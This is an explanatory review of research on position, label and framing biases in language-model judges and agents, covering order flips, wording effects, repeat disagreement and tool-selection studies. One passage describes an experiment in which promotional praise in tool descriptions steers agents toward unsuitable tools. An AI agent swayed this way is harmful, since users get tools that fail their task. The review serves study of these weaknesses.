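Language models can also favor particular letters in multiple-choice tests, much as Claude-v1 favored the name "Assistant A". In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023; a different team from the one behind MT-Bench) tested 20 models on exam-style questions with lettered options. The accuracy of llama-30B rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

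To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, the researchers measured how much GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. On the benchmark MMLU, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" might label the first option, left it almost unchanged at 5.1. Removing the letters and asking the model to write out its chosen answer reduced it to 1.0. Most of the bias therefore came from the letters.

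However, even without letters, llama-30B had a pronounced bias towards some positions. Two Llama 2 models became slightly more biased on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because their letter and position preferences had been cancelling each other out.

Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, studied models that are given an image and choose among lettered options. Reversing the list changed between 3.5% and 45% of answers from four Qwen models, depending on the model and dataset. Zhang then rotated the list so that each option occupied every slot, and averaged the log-probabilities. This would cancel the slot effect if a slot added the same amount to any option in it. Averaging reduced the flips in every case but didn't eliminate them, so the effect of a slot (p in the terms used above) partly depends on which options are in it and around it.

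In Zhang's main test, each letter stayed with its slot, so rotating the options can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the slot, but it can separate both from a preference for the option itself. In EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the ten possible answers always appear in the same order, with "annual crop" first and "pasture" sixth. Qwen3-VL-4B chose "pasture" for only 3.1% of images, although the true share was 6.7%. Rotating the list raised its accuracy on pasture from 30% to 51% and lowered its accuracy on annual crops from 55% to 36%. Part of its original accuracy on annual crops had come from a preference for the first slot or the letter A.

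Correcting for a model's apparent bias toward some answers can also be a mistake. On a set of varied questions about images, the overall probability that the models gave to an answer correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with how often that answer was correct, so the correction would have removed real knowledge.

### Habits from training data

Wu and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on data in which the answer was always in the first or the last position. Networks with positional encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with causal attention and no positional encoding learned to favour only the beginning. Training data can therefore create a position bias, but the architecture limits which biases a network can learn.

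The evidence for large models is less direct. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) proposes that models trained to sort search results learn to favour early passages, partly because relevant passages are unevenly distributed in their training data.

Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may also learn to favor the second option. They gave five models 807 pairs of arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One argument in each pair had succeeded. All five models did better when the successful argument came second, and Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 82.3%. But when the models compared answers to general questions, four of the five did better with the preferred answer first. Each model's architecture was the same in both tests, so architecture alone can't have determined which position worked better. The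 researchers guess that strong arguments in online debates often come after the weaker ones they rebut, and that the models picked up this pattern, but they didn't test this explanation.

The frequency of answer labels in the training data does not explain well why models prefer certain labels. If models preferred "C" because it was the most common answer in their training data, models trained on the same data should share the preference. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent pattern among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suspect a complicated interaction between the data, its order, the model's size and the training settings.

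### Close for the model, or close in fact

The causes above all contribute to p, while m depends on how well the model can tell the options apart. Flips are concentrated where m is small, which can happen even when one option is clearly better. When Labruna and colleagues removed the passage but kept the same two answers, one of them correct, Gemini 1.5's accuracy began to depend heavily on order because the model no longer had the evidence that distinguished them. Likewise, Qwen3-1.7B flipped on half of its JudgeBench pairs, although one answer in each was correct.

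Sometimes a model contains useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface. Even after the researchers averaged over both orders, the verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe on the same judges' activations reached 68.6% agreement after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

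So even if the coding agent flips between two libraries, one of them might have a serious flaw that the model missed or gave too little weight.

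## How much do wording and surrounding text change the choice?

In the library example, only the order of the two descriptions changes between steps. In real use, the wording and surrounding text can change too. An agent might ask which library is better at step 4, and whether there is any reason to avoid B at step 11. It might read a search result the first time and the library's own web page the second time. By step 11, the prompt also contains everything the agent did in between. Any of these differences could change the choice, but a changed choice is not always an error, because new text can contain new evidence.

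### When does a change in the text carry information?

A sentence is evidence for library A if it is more likely to appear when A is the better choice than when B is. Let r be the ratio of those two probabilities. By Bayes' rule, a reader should add the logarithm of r to their log-odds that A is better. When r is 1, the sentence is pure framing and should not change the reader's log-odds.

Suppose 60% of good libraries and 50% of bad ones are described as popular by their developers. The word has an r of 1.2, enough to raise a reader's confidence in A from 50% to about 55%. That is a fair reason to pick A if the two libraries otherwise look identical, but not if A can't read the file format the program needs. So a shift in a model's choices can be an error either because the text is irrelevant to the decision or because the model gives it too much weight.

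*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if the paraphrases might legitimately be read differently. For example, a reader may take "Which library is better?" to be about overall quality and "Which library should I use?" to be about how well each library fits the existing code.

The same test determines whether a later comparison counts as a re-decision. If the new text at step 11 is real evidence, switching to B may be justified.

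### Rewording the question

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers to ten questions with two different prompts, 20 times per question with each prompt. One prompt begins "You are an impartial judge" and lists overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness as the points of comparison. The other begins "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator" and includes an instruction to think step by step about which response better satisfies the request. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question (25%).

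The second prompt drops the list of criteria and asks for reasoning, so the two prompts are not quite semantically equivalent, although Yagubyan describes them that way. Either change could legitimately affect a close verdict. Chance may also explain part of the result, because the experiment has no control in which a judge gets the same prompt in two separate sets of 20 runs. In Yagubyan's main experiment, a random 20 out of 50 identical runs had the same majority as the full 50 about 97% of the time. At that rate, chance alone would change roughly one of the 20 majorities, and probably not five. Wording therefore likely has a real effect, but ten questions are too few to measure it well.

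Reversing the question avoids the problem of paraphrases, because the right answer to the new question follows from the answer to the old one. A judge that names one of two summaries as the more coherent should name the other as the less coherent. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on ten models, all now old. When the models compared summaries without first writing out their reasoning, the share of verdicts they reversed correctly ranged from 48.9% (Llama-3-8B) to 84.9% (DeepSeek-chat-v2), compared with 50% for random guessing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help.

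In these results, models that were less sensitive to order were not always less sensitive to wording. Llama-3-8B gave the same verdict in both orders on 76.1% of the summary pairs, far more often than it handled the reversed question correctly. DeepSeek-chat-v2 showed the opposite pattern, giving the same verdict in both orders 72.8% of the time. A model that rarely changes its verdict when the order is swapped may therefore still mishandle a reworded question.

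A single word in the question can also bias the answer towards that word. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 small arithmetic problems about two people, such as how much money each one spent. The models had to report whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. The researchers varied the prompt in 14 ways. Some versions asked a leading question, such as whether Person A spent more, or, in the paired version, whether Person A spent less. Others added a remark, such as that Person A often spends more.

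Six models from 2024 and 2025 tended to err toward the answer that matched the word in the prompt. With neutral wording, they rarely answered "equal" by mistake. When the prompt contained "equal", they made that mistake on up to 94% of the problems where it was possible. The wording affected larger models less, and free-form reasoning brought most of the error rates below 30%.

A leading question contains no information about the sums, so it counts as pure framing. The added remarks do offer some evidence, because if Person A often spends less, then Person B probably spends more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors were consistent with that inference. It wrongly answered "more" on 51–58% of the available problems after a remark containing "less", but on only 25–28% after one containing "more". The remark doesn't justify getting the arithmetic wrong, but the model may have used its meaning and not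 just repeated a word.

Some of the errors arose in how the models reported their answers. When they had to reason and answer in a fixed data format, they often solved the problem correctly but then reported that Person A spent less, instead of that Person B spent more. A program that reads only the final word would still act on the wrong answer.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's preference rankings stayed consistent whether the prompt asked which option it preferred or which it would select. By contrast, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that small variations in such prompts changed both the preferences and their consistency. With the two worst wordings, about 28% of a model's choices between first names contradicted the best ranking researchers could fit to them. The two findings are compatible because most pairs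 in a long ranking are far apart, so two rankings can correlate strongly even if many neighbouring items swap places.

### Rewording the options

Descriptions of what is saved and what is lost contain the same information if both give complete figures. For example, a treatment that saves 200 of 600 patients loses the other 400. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models a choice between a safe and a risky option, described by either what would be saved or what would be lost. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording.

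The gap shrank in all six models when they read two cards with information about the options before choosing. That would fit the earlier finding that irrelevant features matter most when there is little else to base a choice on. But the cards also changed the format of the prompt, and most of their content counted against the risky option, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more information.

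*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports another large shift, in a voting problem given to 82 models. The models chose option B in 4.3% of replies when the wording emphasised individual risk, and in 68.8% when it was cooperative. The researchers describe the two versions as logically equivalent. But even with the same payoffs, the best vote depends on how others vote, and a voter who assumes that everyone has read the same cooperative text could reasonably expect more of them to choose B.

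Agents that pick software tools can encounter advertising, because many find their tools in public directories where each provider writes its own description. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, built pairs of descriptions for the same kind of tool and added praise to one description in each pair. For a weather tool, the praise might be the phrase "A world-class weather forecast tool", or a claim that the tool was popular among developers, had the backing of well-known software architects, or would delight users. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call one of the two tools. Wang ran every trial in both orders to average out the effect of position.

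Using all four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. The increases were 35 and 31 points in a separate set of applications that Wang kept aside until the analysis was settled. A checkable specification, such as the forecast's resolution, helped a tool about as much as a single superlative.

These shifts are hard to call errors, even though they are large. When two tools are otherwise equivalent, even very weak evidence is enough reason to pick one, and little is lost if the evidence is worthless. A true claim that a tool is popular is some evidence of its quality, but a provider's superlative is very little, because providers gain from adding one however good or bad their tool is.

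Wang's more telling test gave the praise to a tool that couldn't do the job. Here no plausible value of r would justify choosing it. The result depended on why the tool was unsuitable:

| Limit of the praised tool | Model | Chosen without praise | Chosen with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong region or language | nano and mini | 0% | 0% |
| Numeric limit too small | nano | 16% | 51% |
| Numeric limit too small | mini | 0% | 21% |

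Praise misled the models most when the limit was hard to compare with the request. For a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. For an email to 120 people, it chose a tool limited to 3 recipients in 20% of trials with praise and none without it. Wang divided the results by type of limit only after seeing the data, and the numeric cases cover four applications for nano and two for mini. Still, the pattern fits the idea of a margin, in which praise can sway the choice when the model already finds the comparison difficult but can't overcome an obvious disqualification.

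Nano's share of correct choices on the numeric cases rose from 49% to 88% when the descriptions left out the sales text and listed their limits as separate fields. The share was already 84% with ordinary prose that left out the sales text, so nano could usually compare the numbers when they appeared without it.

Tone alone can have a similar effect on some judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They had a language model rewrite the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. This lowered the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99% to 42%. An angry explanation of a sum is as correct as a calm one, but the judges were also told to consider qualities such as helpfulness, and a reader might reasonably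 find the angry version less helpful. That could justify some of the drop in accuracy, but it is unlikely to justify a fall to below chance.

Unlike Yagubyan, Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts changed on repetition alone. They subtracted that share from the share that changed with the altered text. By this measure, ordinary language-model judges from 2026 were less biased than the decision models, and swapping the two answers hardly affected them. However, each pair in the swap test had a known better answer, and swapping tends to change fewer verdicts for such pairs than for near-identical ones.

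### Changing the text around the options

The rest of the prompt can also change while the options stay word for word the same. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score answers from 1 to 5, one answer at a time. The prompt included a list describing what each score meant. The standard version listed the scores from 1 to 5, and other versions listed them from 5 to 1 or started in the middle. The meaning of each score never changed, so the order carried no information.

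The order in which the possible scores were listed affected which one the models chose. If order had no effect, each position in the list would be chosen 20% of the time over ten balanced orders. When scoring a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the one listed first 27.8% of the time.

The researchers ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, once by their scores under the standard order and once by their average scores over the ten orders. The top candidate differed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. This figure probably overstates how often a change of order reverses a real preference, because some of the changes may be broken ties. At temperature zero, a judge gives nearly the same whole-number score each time it reads the standard list, so several candidates may tie for first place. Averaging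 over ten orders produces fractions that separate them. The comparison is also between one order and an average, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to switch if it uses one order at step 4 and another at step 11.

In a separate experiment, the prompt asked for several scores at once, such as for a summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the researchers moved each criterion through every place in the list. The average score for a criterion shifted by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale. The order shouldn't affect the scores, even if a reader might take the first criterion to be the most important, because the models gave each criterion its own score.

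Rewording an instruction can also change a model's choice. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges with rewordings of a safety policy that a prior check had certified as equivalent. The judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases. For any two judges, both flipped on less than a fifth of the cases where at least one did, so the flips can't simply be the result of a few cases that everyone finds ambiguous.

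Text about other decisions can also influence a choice. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave models a sentence about a shopper, then asked them to choose between a standard product and a more expensive premium one. For a chef's knife, one version of the sentence said that the shopper had earned a small reward and that the purchase felt like "a reasonable treat". The other called it an ordinary purchase and a practical choice. Averaged over five kinds of sentence, models chose the premium product more than twice as often after the indulgent version as after the practical one.

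The researchers then moved these sentences away from the choice. They placed eight example problems about other products before a neutral question and left out answers the model could copy. Across seven Gemma and Qwen models, the share of premium choices was 49% when all eight examples were practical and 74% when all eight were indulgent. Changing one example from practical to indulgent added about three percentage points.

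Much of this is legitimate evidence of what the shopper wants. A shopper who asks for a replacement "without overpaying" has stated a preference, and the model should take it into account. The eight examples are less direct, but they also describe a shopper's purchases in the first person. If the same person makes all nine requests and treats themselves in the first eight, they may well want the better product in the ninth. Sun and colleagues suggest that such inferences may explain why the frontier models in their sample were among the most sensitive to context.

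One pair of sentences is harder to count as evidence about which product to choose. The shopper pays with either a gift card or a checking account and keeps any unspent money in both cases, so the method of payment doesn't change what either product costs or does. The gift card still raised premium choices by 36% in relative terms, the smallest of the five effects. Across the five pairs, the sentences had the most influence when a model was nearly indifferent between the two products under the neutral prompt, which is also when a verdict is sensitive to order.

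### Changes that nobody intends

Developers usually write the judging instructions and the scoring scale into an agent's program, so these stay the same from step to step. But they can vary if the agent writes its own. A coding agent that writes a new list of criteria each time it compares the libraries could easily put speed first at step 4 and ease of use first at step 11.

The question and the descriptions are more likely to drift, because the model writes much of this text itself. An agent might note that a library passed 95 of 100 tests, then later summarize this as five failures. When a program like Codex shortens a long conversation, it might reduce a paragraph about library B to "reliable and widely used". If the paragraph also mentioned a file-size limit, the summary leaves out the reason not to choose B. In Wang's experiment, by contrast, the model could always read the limit. An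 agent that switches to B because of such a summary may be responding sensibly to the text it has, but it has learned nothing new about either library.

The surrounding text changes at every step as the agent works. Several steps spent reducing costs could act like the eight practical examples and make the agent favour the cheaper option in an unrelated decision. If the user asked for low costs throughout the project, the agent can reasonably infer that the request covers this decision too. If the user asked for low costs in only one part of the project, this is a framing effect.

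An agent's notes may also contain its earlier verdicts, such as a score or a label marking one library as the default. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores and notes about revisions affect a judge's new scores. An old score has some value as evidence when the agent can no longer see what it was based on. It has much less when the agent is rereading the same descriptions, because the score only repeats a judgment of facts already in the prompt.

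## How much does the choice vary when nothing in the prompt changes?

A coding agent could read the same library descriptions, in the same order and with the same surrounding text, and still choose library A on one run and library B on the next. A test of order or wording therefore means little unless we also know the repeat disagreement, the chance that two runs of the same prompt produce different choices.

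### Random draws

One reason a model can answer the same prompt differently is that each token is drawn at random from the model's probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this draw is equivalent to multiplying a random number for each possible next token by the temperature, adding it to that token's score, and taking the token with the highest total. The result depends on the size of the gap between the scores relative to the temperature.

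In the library example with A first, the gap is 0.85. At temperature 1, the model picks A 70% of the time, and two runs disagree 42% of the time. Halving the temperature raises A's share to 84% and lowers the disagreement to 26%. Doubling it lowers A's share to 60% and raises the disagreement to 48%. If the gap were large enough for the model to pick A 99% of the time at temperature 1, two runs would disagree only 2% of the time.

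A model that reasons in writing samples each token, so two runs can diverge long before the final choice. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how such a small difference can lead an agent to a different tool call or code edit, which then changes what it sees next. The paper separates this from cases in which the prompt itself has changed, for example because a search returned a different page. In those cases the prompt differs even if the user's request is the same.

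### Differences at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

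The same prompt can produce different outputs because the order in which a model adds numbers depends partly on other people's requests. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up the sums, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of the variation. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), they attribute it to the changing load on the server and reject the common explanation that results depend on which processor core finishes first. Earlier experiments summarized in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that the number and type of processors and the precision of the arithmetic can also change a model's output at temperature zero.

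Reusing earlier calculations is a further source of variation in agents. Each Codex prompt begins with a copy of the previous one, which lets the server reuse its calculations for that part. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this can change the answer even when the server handles one request at a time, because reuse changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass.

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size, but doing so slows the model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's code produced identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that the team behind the SGLang serving software later cut that reduction to about 34%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required identical output slowed its entire batch by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why such methods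 are used mostly for debugging and verification.

These numerical differences are tiny, so at temperature zero they change a choice only when the top two continuations are almost equally probable. In the library example, the log-odds of A are +0.85 in one order and −0.41 in the other, and a change in the third decimal place would affect neither choice. The choice is fragile when the margin and the effect of position nearly cancel out. Written reasoning makes the choice more fragile, because a near-tie at any token could change the text that follows.

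*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats these differences as shifts in token probabilities, so they can also matter above temperature zero. But if a shift raises A's probability from 0.700 to 0.701, random sampling will still account for nearly all the disagreement between runs.

### How often repeated runs disagree

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested the effects of both repetition and order on JEV, a commercial typed decision model. In one task, JEV read two people's explanations of how interest rates go up or down and chose the more knowledgeable one. In another, it chose which of two statements showed more uncertainty about what would happen if the US government didn't raise its debt ceiling. It could also call a pair equal.

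When the researchers sent 493 comparisons again unchanged, JEV chose the same winner in 98.6% of cases, and its probabilities moved by an average of 0.012. Swapping the two statements changed the winner on 8.8% of pairs in the first task and 8.5% in the second. Swapping thus changed the winner about six times as often as repetition did, assuming the 493 repeated comparisons were about as closely matched as the rest. JEV writes no text, so the 1.4% of winners that changed on repetition may come from numerical differences, but its maker, TypeSafe, hasn't published how it works.

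JEV's probabilities predicted well which pairs would flip. The table covers the interest-rate pairs for which JEV chose a winner in both orders.

| Probability JEV gave its choice | Pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

A winner could have a probability below 0.50 because "equal" was a third possible answer. These uncertain choices made up a fifth of the pairs but about 84% of the flips.

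Judges that generate text can be much less steady. In the main experiment of *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. The medians were lower, at 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, because a minority of questions caused most of the variation. Each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight questions, while GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on eight questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible only because a tie counted as a third outcome.

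Yagubyan calls this share the flip rate and takes it to mean that about one in seven verdicts would change on a second run. That understates the chance of a change, because either run could give the minority verdict. If 14% of verdicts on a question differ from the majority and there are no ties, two runs will give different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%.

More seriously, the 50 prompts for each question weren't identical, because Yagubyan randomized which answer came first. The 13.6% therefore combines the effects of order and sampling. The same problem affects a follow-up at temperature zero, in which the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to numerical differences in the service. But one question still had a rate of 50% over ten runs, and a judge with no randomness would produce about the same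 split if it always picked the first answer.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) also found low stability on MT-Bench. Qwen 3, the most consistent judge in that test, gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. In each of the other cases, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so on average two runs disagreed on at least 26% of all cases. By contrast, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small judges repeated their scores exactly in 97.3% and 92.3% of cases. These judges scored one answer at a time, so they didn't have to choose between two similar answers.

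### Separating order from chance

Suppose a model picks A with probability p when A comes first and with probability q when B comes first. Call the chance that one run in each order gives different choices the order disagreement. It happens if the model picks A and then B, or B and then A:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq

Two runs with A first disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs with B first disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The average repeat disagreement is therefore

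p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which equals (p − q)². This is the part of the order disagreement that repetition alone doesn't explain. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model picks A equally often in both orders.

In the library example, p is 0.70 and q is 0.40. The order disagreement is 1.10 − 0.56 = 0.54, and the average repeat disagreement is 1.10 − 0.65 = 0.45. The difference is 0.09, or (0.70 − 0.40)². The agent would pick different libraries in 54% of tests that swapped the order, but also in 45% of tests that kept it the same. At temperature zero, where the agent always takes the first-shown library, the repeat disagreement would fall to zero and the order disagreement would rise to 100%.

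A model that chooses between two options with equal probability has p = q = 0.5. Its order disagreement and repeat disagreement are both 50%, so it has no position bias. Another model could also flip on 50% of pairs by always choosing the first slot on half of them and always judging the other half on merit. A single swap test gives the same flip rate for both models, but repeating each prompt would distinguish them.

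Steady answers don't show that order has no effect. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picks the first answer makes the same choice every time the prompt is repeated, yet has the largest possible position bias. They call the combination of high repeatability and severe position bias the "consistency-bias paradox".

The identity also holds for averages over many pairs if the runs are independent and there are no ties. Even without repeated runs, a published average lean gives a minimum for the part that order explains. The lean on a single pair is (p − q)/2, so (p − q)² is four times the square of the lean. Since the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, order must account for at least four times the square of the average lean.

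In Mazur's story benchmark, GPT-5.4 had a flip rate of 66.3% and a lean of 32.3 points. Four times 0.323² is 0.42, so order accounts for at least 42 of the 66 points and chance for at most 25. Qwen3.5-122B had a lean of only 6.7 points, so the minimum share due to order is about 2 of the 52 points in its flip rate.

Randomizing the order, as Yagubyan did, gives a disagreement rate halfway between the repeat disagreement and the order disagreement. Any two runs have the same order half the time and opposite orders the other half, so in the library example they would disagree 49.5% of the time. This overstates the repeat disagreement of 45% and understates the order disagreement of 54%. Yagubyan could have calculated both rates by counting the verdicts separately for each order.

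### Is the rest noise around one ranking?

The simplest explanation for why a model chooses differently when the same prompt is repeated is that it has a single ranking but applies it with random error. Each option has a fixed score, and the model adds independent random noise to both scores before picking the higher total. This explanation can be tested with any three options. If the model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

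In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this prediction on seven open-weight models. The models repeatedly compared 50 jokes, 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 kinds of people in dilemmas where a runaway car must hit one of two people. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of the prediction, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if the choices reflected a single ranking with noise.

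The real shortfalls were larger, even when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately. Averaged over sets of three options, they were typically larger by between 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, and 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

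Labels could explain some of this. The researchers gave the options random letters, but according to their published procedure, they drew the letters once for each pair and kept them the same in every wording and order. If a model tends to pick certain letters, that tendency would shift its choices on each pair in an arbitrary but constant direction. This could violate the prediction even if the model had only one ranking, and fixing the wording and order wouldn't remove the effect. The researchers mention that the test could be repeated with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order.

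One proposal is that a model has several rankings and uses one of them for each choice. Suppose a model is equally likely to use the ranking A, B, C, the ranking B, C, A, or the ranking C, A, B. It will pick A over B two thirds of the time, and will pick B over C and C over A just as often. Each ranking is consistent, but the model's most frequent choices form a cycle.

To test this idea, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them from the rest. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted at least as well as a single ranking. The mixture helped most on the half-lives and the car dilemmas, and little or not at all on the jokes and city populations. The problem with the letters affects this evidence less, because a random letter on one pair doesn't help predict the letters on a hidden pair.

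Some of the rankings seem to reflect uncertain knowledge. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its main ranking and third in two others, which together accounted for 41% of the model's choices. A coding agent with patchy knowledge of a library might similarly treat it as excellent in one run and poor in another.

However, the mixture doesn't account for all the inconsistencies. It needed only one ranking to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices on each task except the jokes, yet the choices on those other tasks still violated the prediction by more than noise would explain. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish several rankings from a single ranking with correlated noise, as might happen if the same random error affected two similar options. They claim only that the models choose as if they had separate rankings, not to have found such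 rankings inside them.

When the options differ in just two numbers, a single ranking works much better. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures risk. The models had to answer with a single token. For the seven open-weight models, the researchers read the scores of the possible answers directly, and for the five proprietary ones they mostly relied on repeated samples. They then estimated how much each model disliked risk by fitting the formula

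V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where V is the value of an investment and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89–98% of the variation in the score gaps once the researchers had averaged out the effect of position.

For example, one investment might return 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 25%. The formula favours the second if β is below 0.0066, so Qwen 3 14B, with a β of 0.0033, should take the riskier investment, and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.0114, should take the safer one.

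When averaged over option position, the models' choices among three investments were also mostly consistent. In cases where a model chose investment A over B and B over C, Claude 4.5 Haiku chose A over C 85.7% of the time, and every other model did so at least 95.7% of the time.

This doesn't contradict Chawla and colleagues' result, because Buchanan and Foster tested only the direction of each preference, not its strength. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's data, JEV's preferences had consistent directions in 98.4% of the sets of three statements checked, but met the stricter requirement on strength in only 80.2%. A model can therefore have a stable favourite even when it is hard to predict from its other choices how strong that preference is, and so how likely a second run is to disagree.

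The investment study also separates order from chance, because the open-weight models' scores involve no random draw. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, the models never changed their choice after the order was swapped. When the higher return came with higher risk, they chose the same position in both orders, and so switched investments, on 14% of pairs. When the two investments had equal value under the formula, this rose to 42%. That is close to the 50% expected from random choice, but it is entirely an effect of order.

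Estimates of risk aversion were stable for only some models when the wording changed. Gemma 4 31B's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three versions of the prompt, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when the prompt presented the same numbers more compactly. Asking for an explanation before the choice increased the position effect in all four models tested this way, so the single-token results may not carry over to agents that reason in writing before they act.

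## Do agents that choose tools and products show the same order effects?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which a model compares two texts and names the better one. An agent usually chooses by calling one of the tools on its list or putting one of several products in a shopping cart. Order might matter less for agents because a real task gives the model more reasons to prefer one option, or it might matter more because nothing forces the model to compare the options before it acts.

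### Tools

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside programs, called servers, to offer tools to a model. The model sees the server's name, the tool's name, a description, and the parameters, but not the tool's code. Parameters are the inputs the tool accepts, such as the recipient, subject and text for an email tool. Several servers may offer a tool for the same job, and the model has to pick one.

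Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested how much each of these four fields affects the choice. They gave requests for everyday tasks to five models from 2026. Each request came with two, three or five tools that could all do the job. The tools differed in only one field, apart from a random two-letter suffix, and each tool appeared in every position equally often. They turned the models' built-in reasoning off or set it to the minimum.

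When two tools for placing an order differed only in the server's name or the tool's name, all five models called the first-listed tool in 92–100% of trials. Even 92% is 42 points above an even split, which implies a flip rate of at least 84% when the tools swap positions. The worst judge on Mazur's near-identical stories had a flip rate of about 73%. When three tools for reporting a problem in a software project differed only in the tool's name, four of the five models still called the first one in 79–96% of trials.

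A difference in parameters outweighed position for one model but not for another. Of two tools for placing orders, one had separate fields for the customer's ID and other details, while the other combined them in a single object. GPT-5.4 mini called the tool with separate fields in 97% of trials and the first-listed tool in only 51%, so its margin between the tools was larger than the effect of position. Qwen3.7-Plus called the first-listed tool every time, which means the same difference in parameters did not give it a large enough margin to overcome position.

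An explicit requirement had a stronger effect than list order. Li and colleagues gave five models a choice of two email tools, only one of which could copy in a second recipient. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models called the first-listed tool in 81–100% of trials. When it did, all five called the tool that could send one in every valid trial, whichever tool was listed first. However, when that tool's main field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", three of the models called the tool in only 53–67% of trials. The new name may have suggested that the tool needed an ID number, not an email address.

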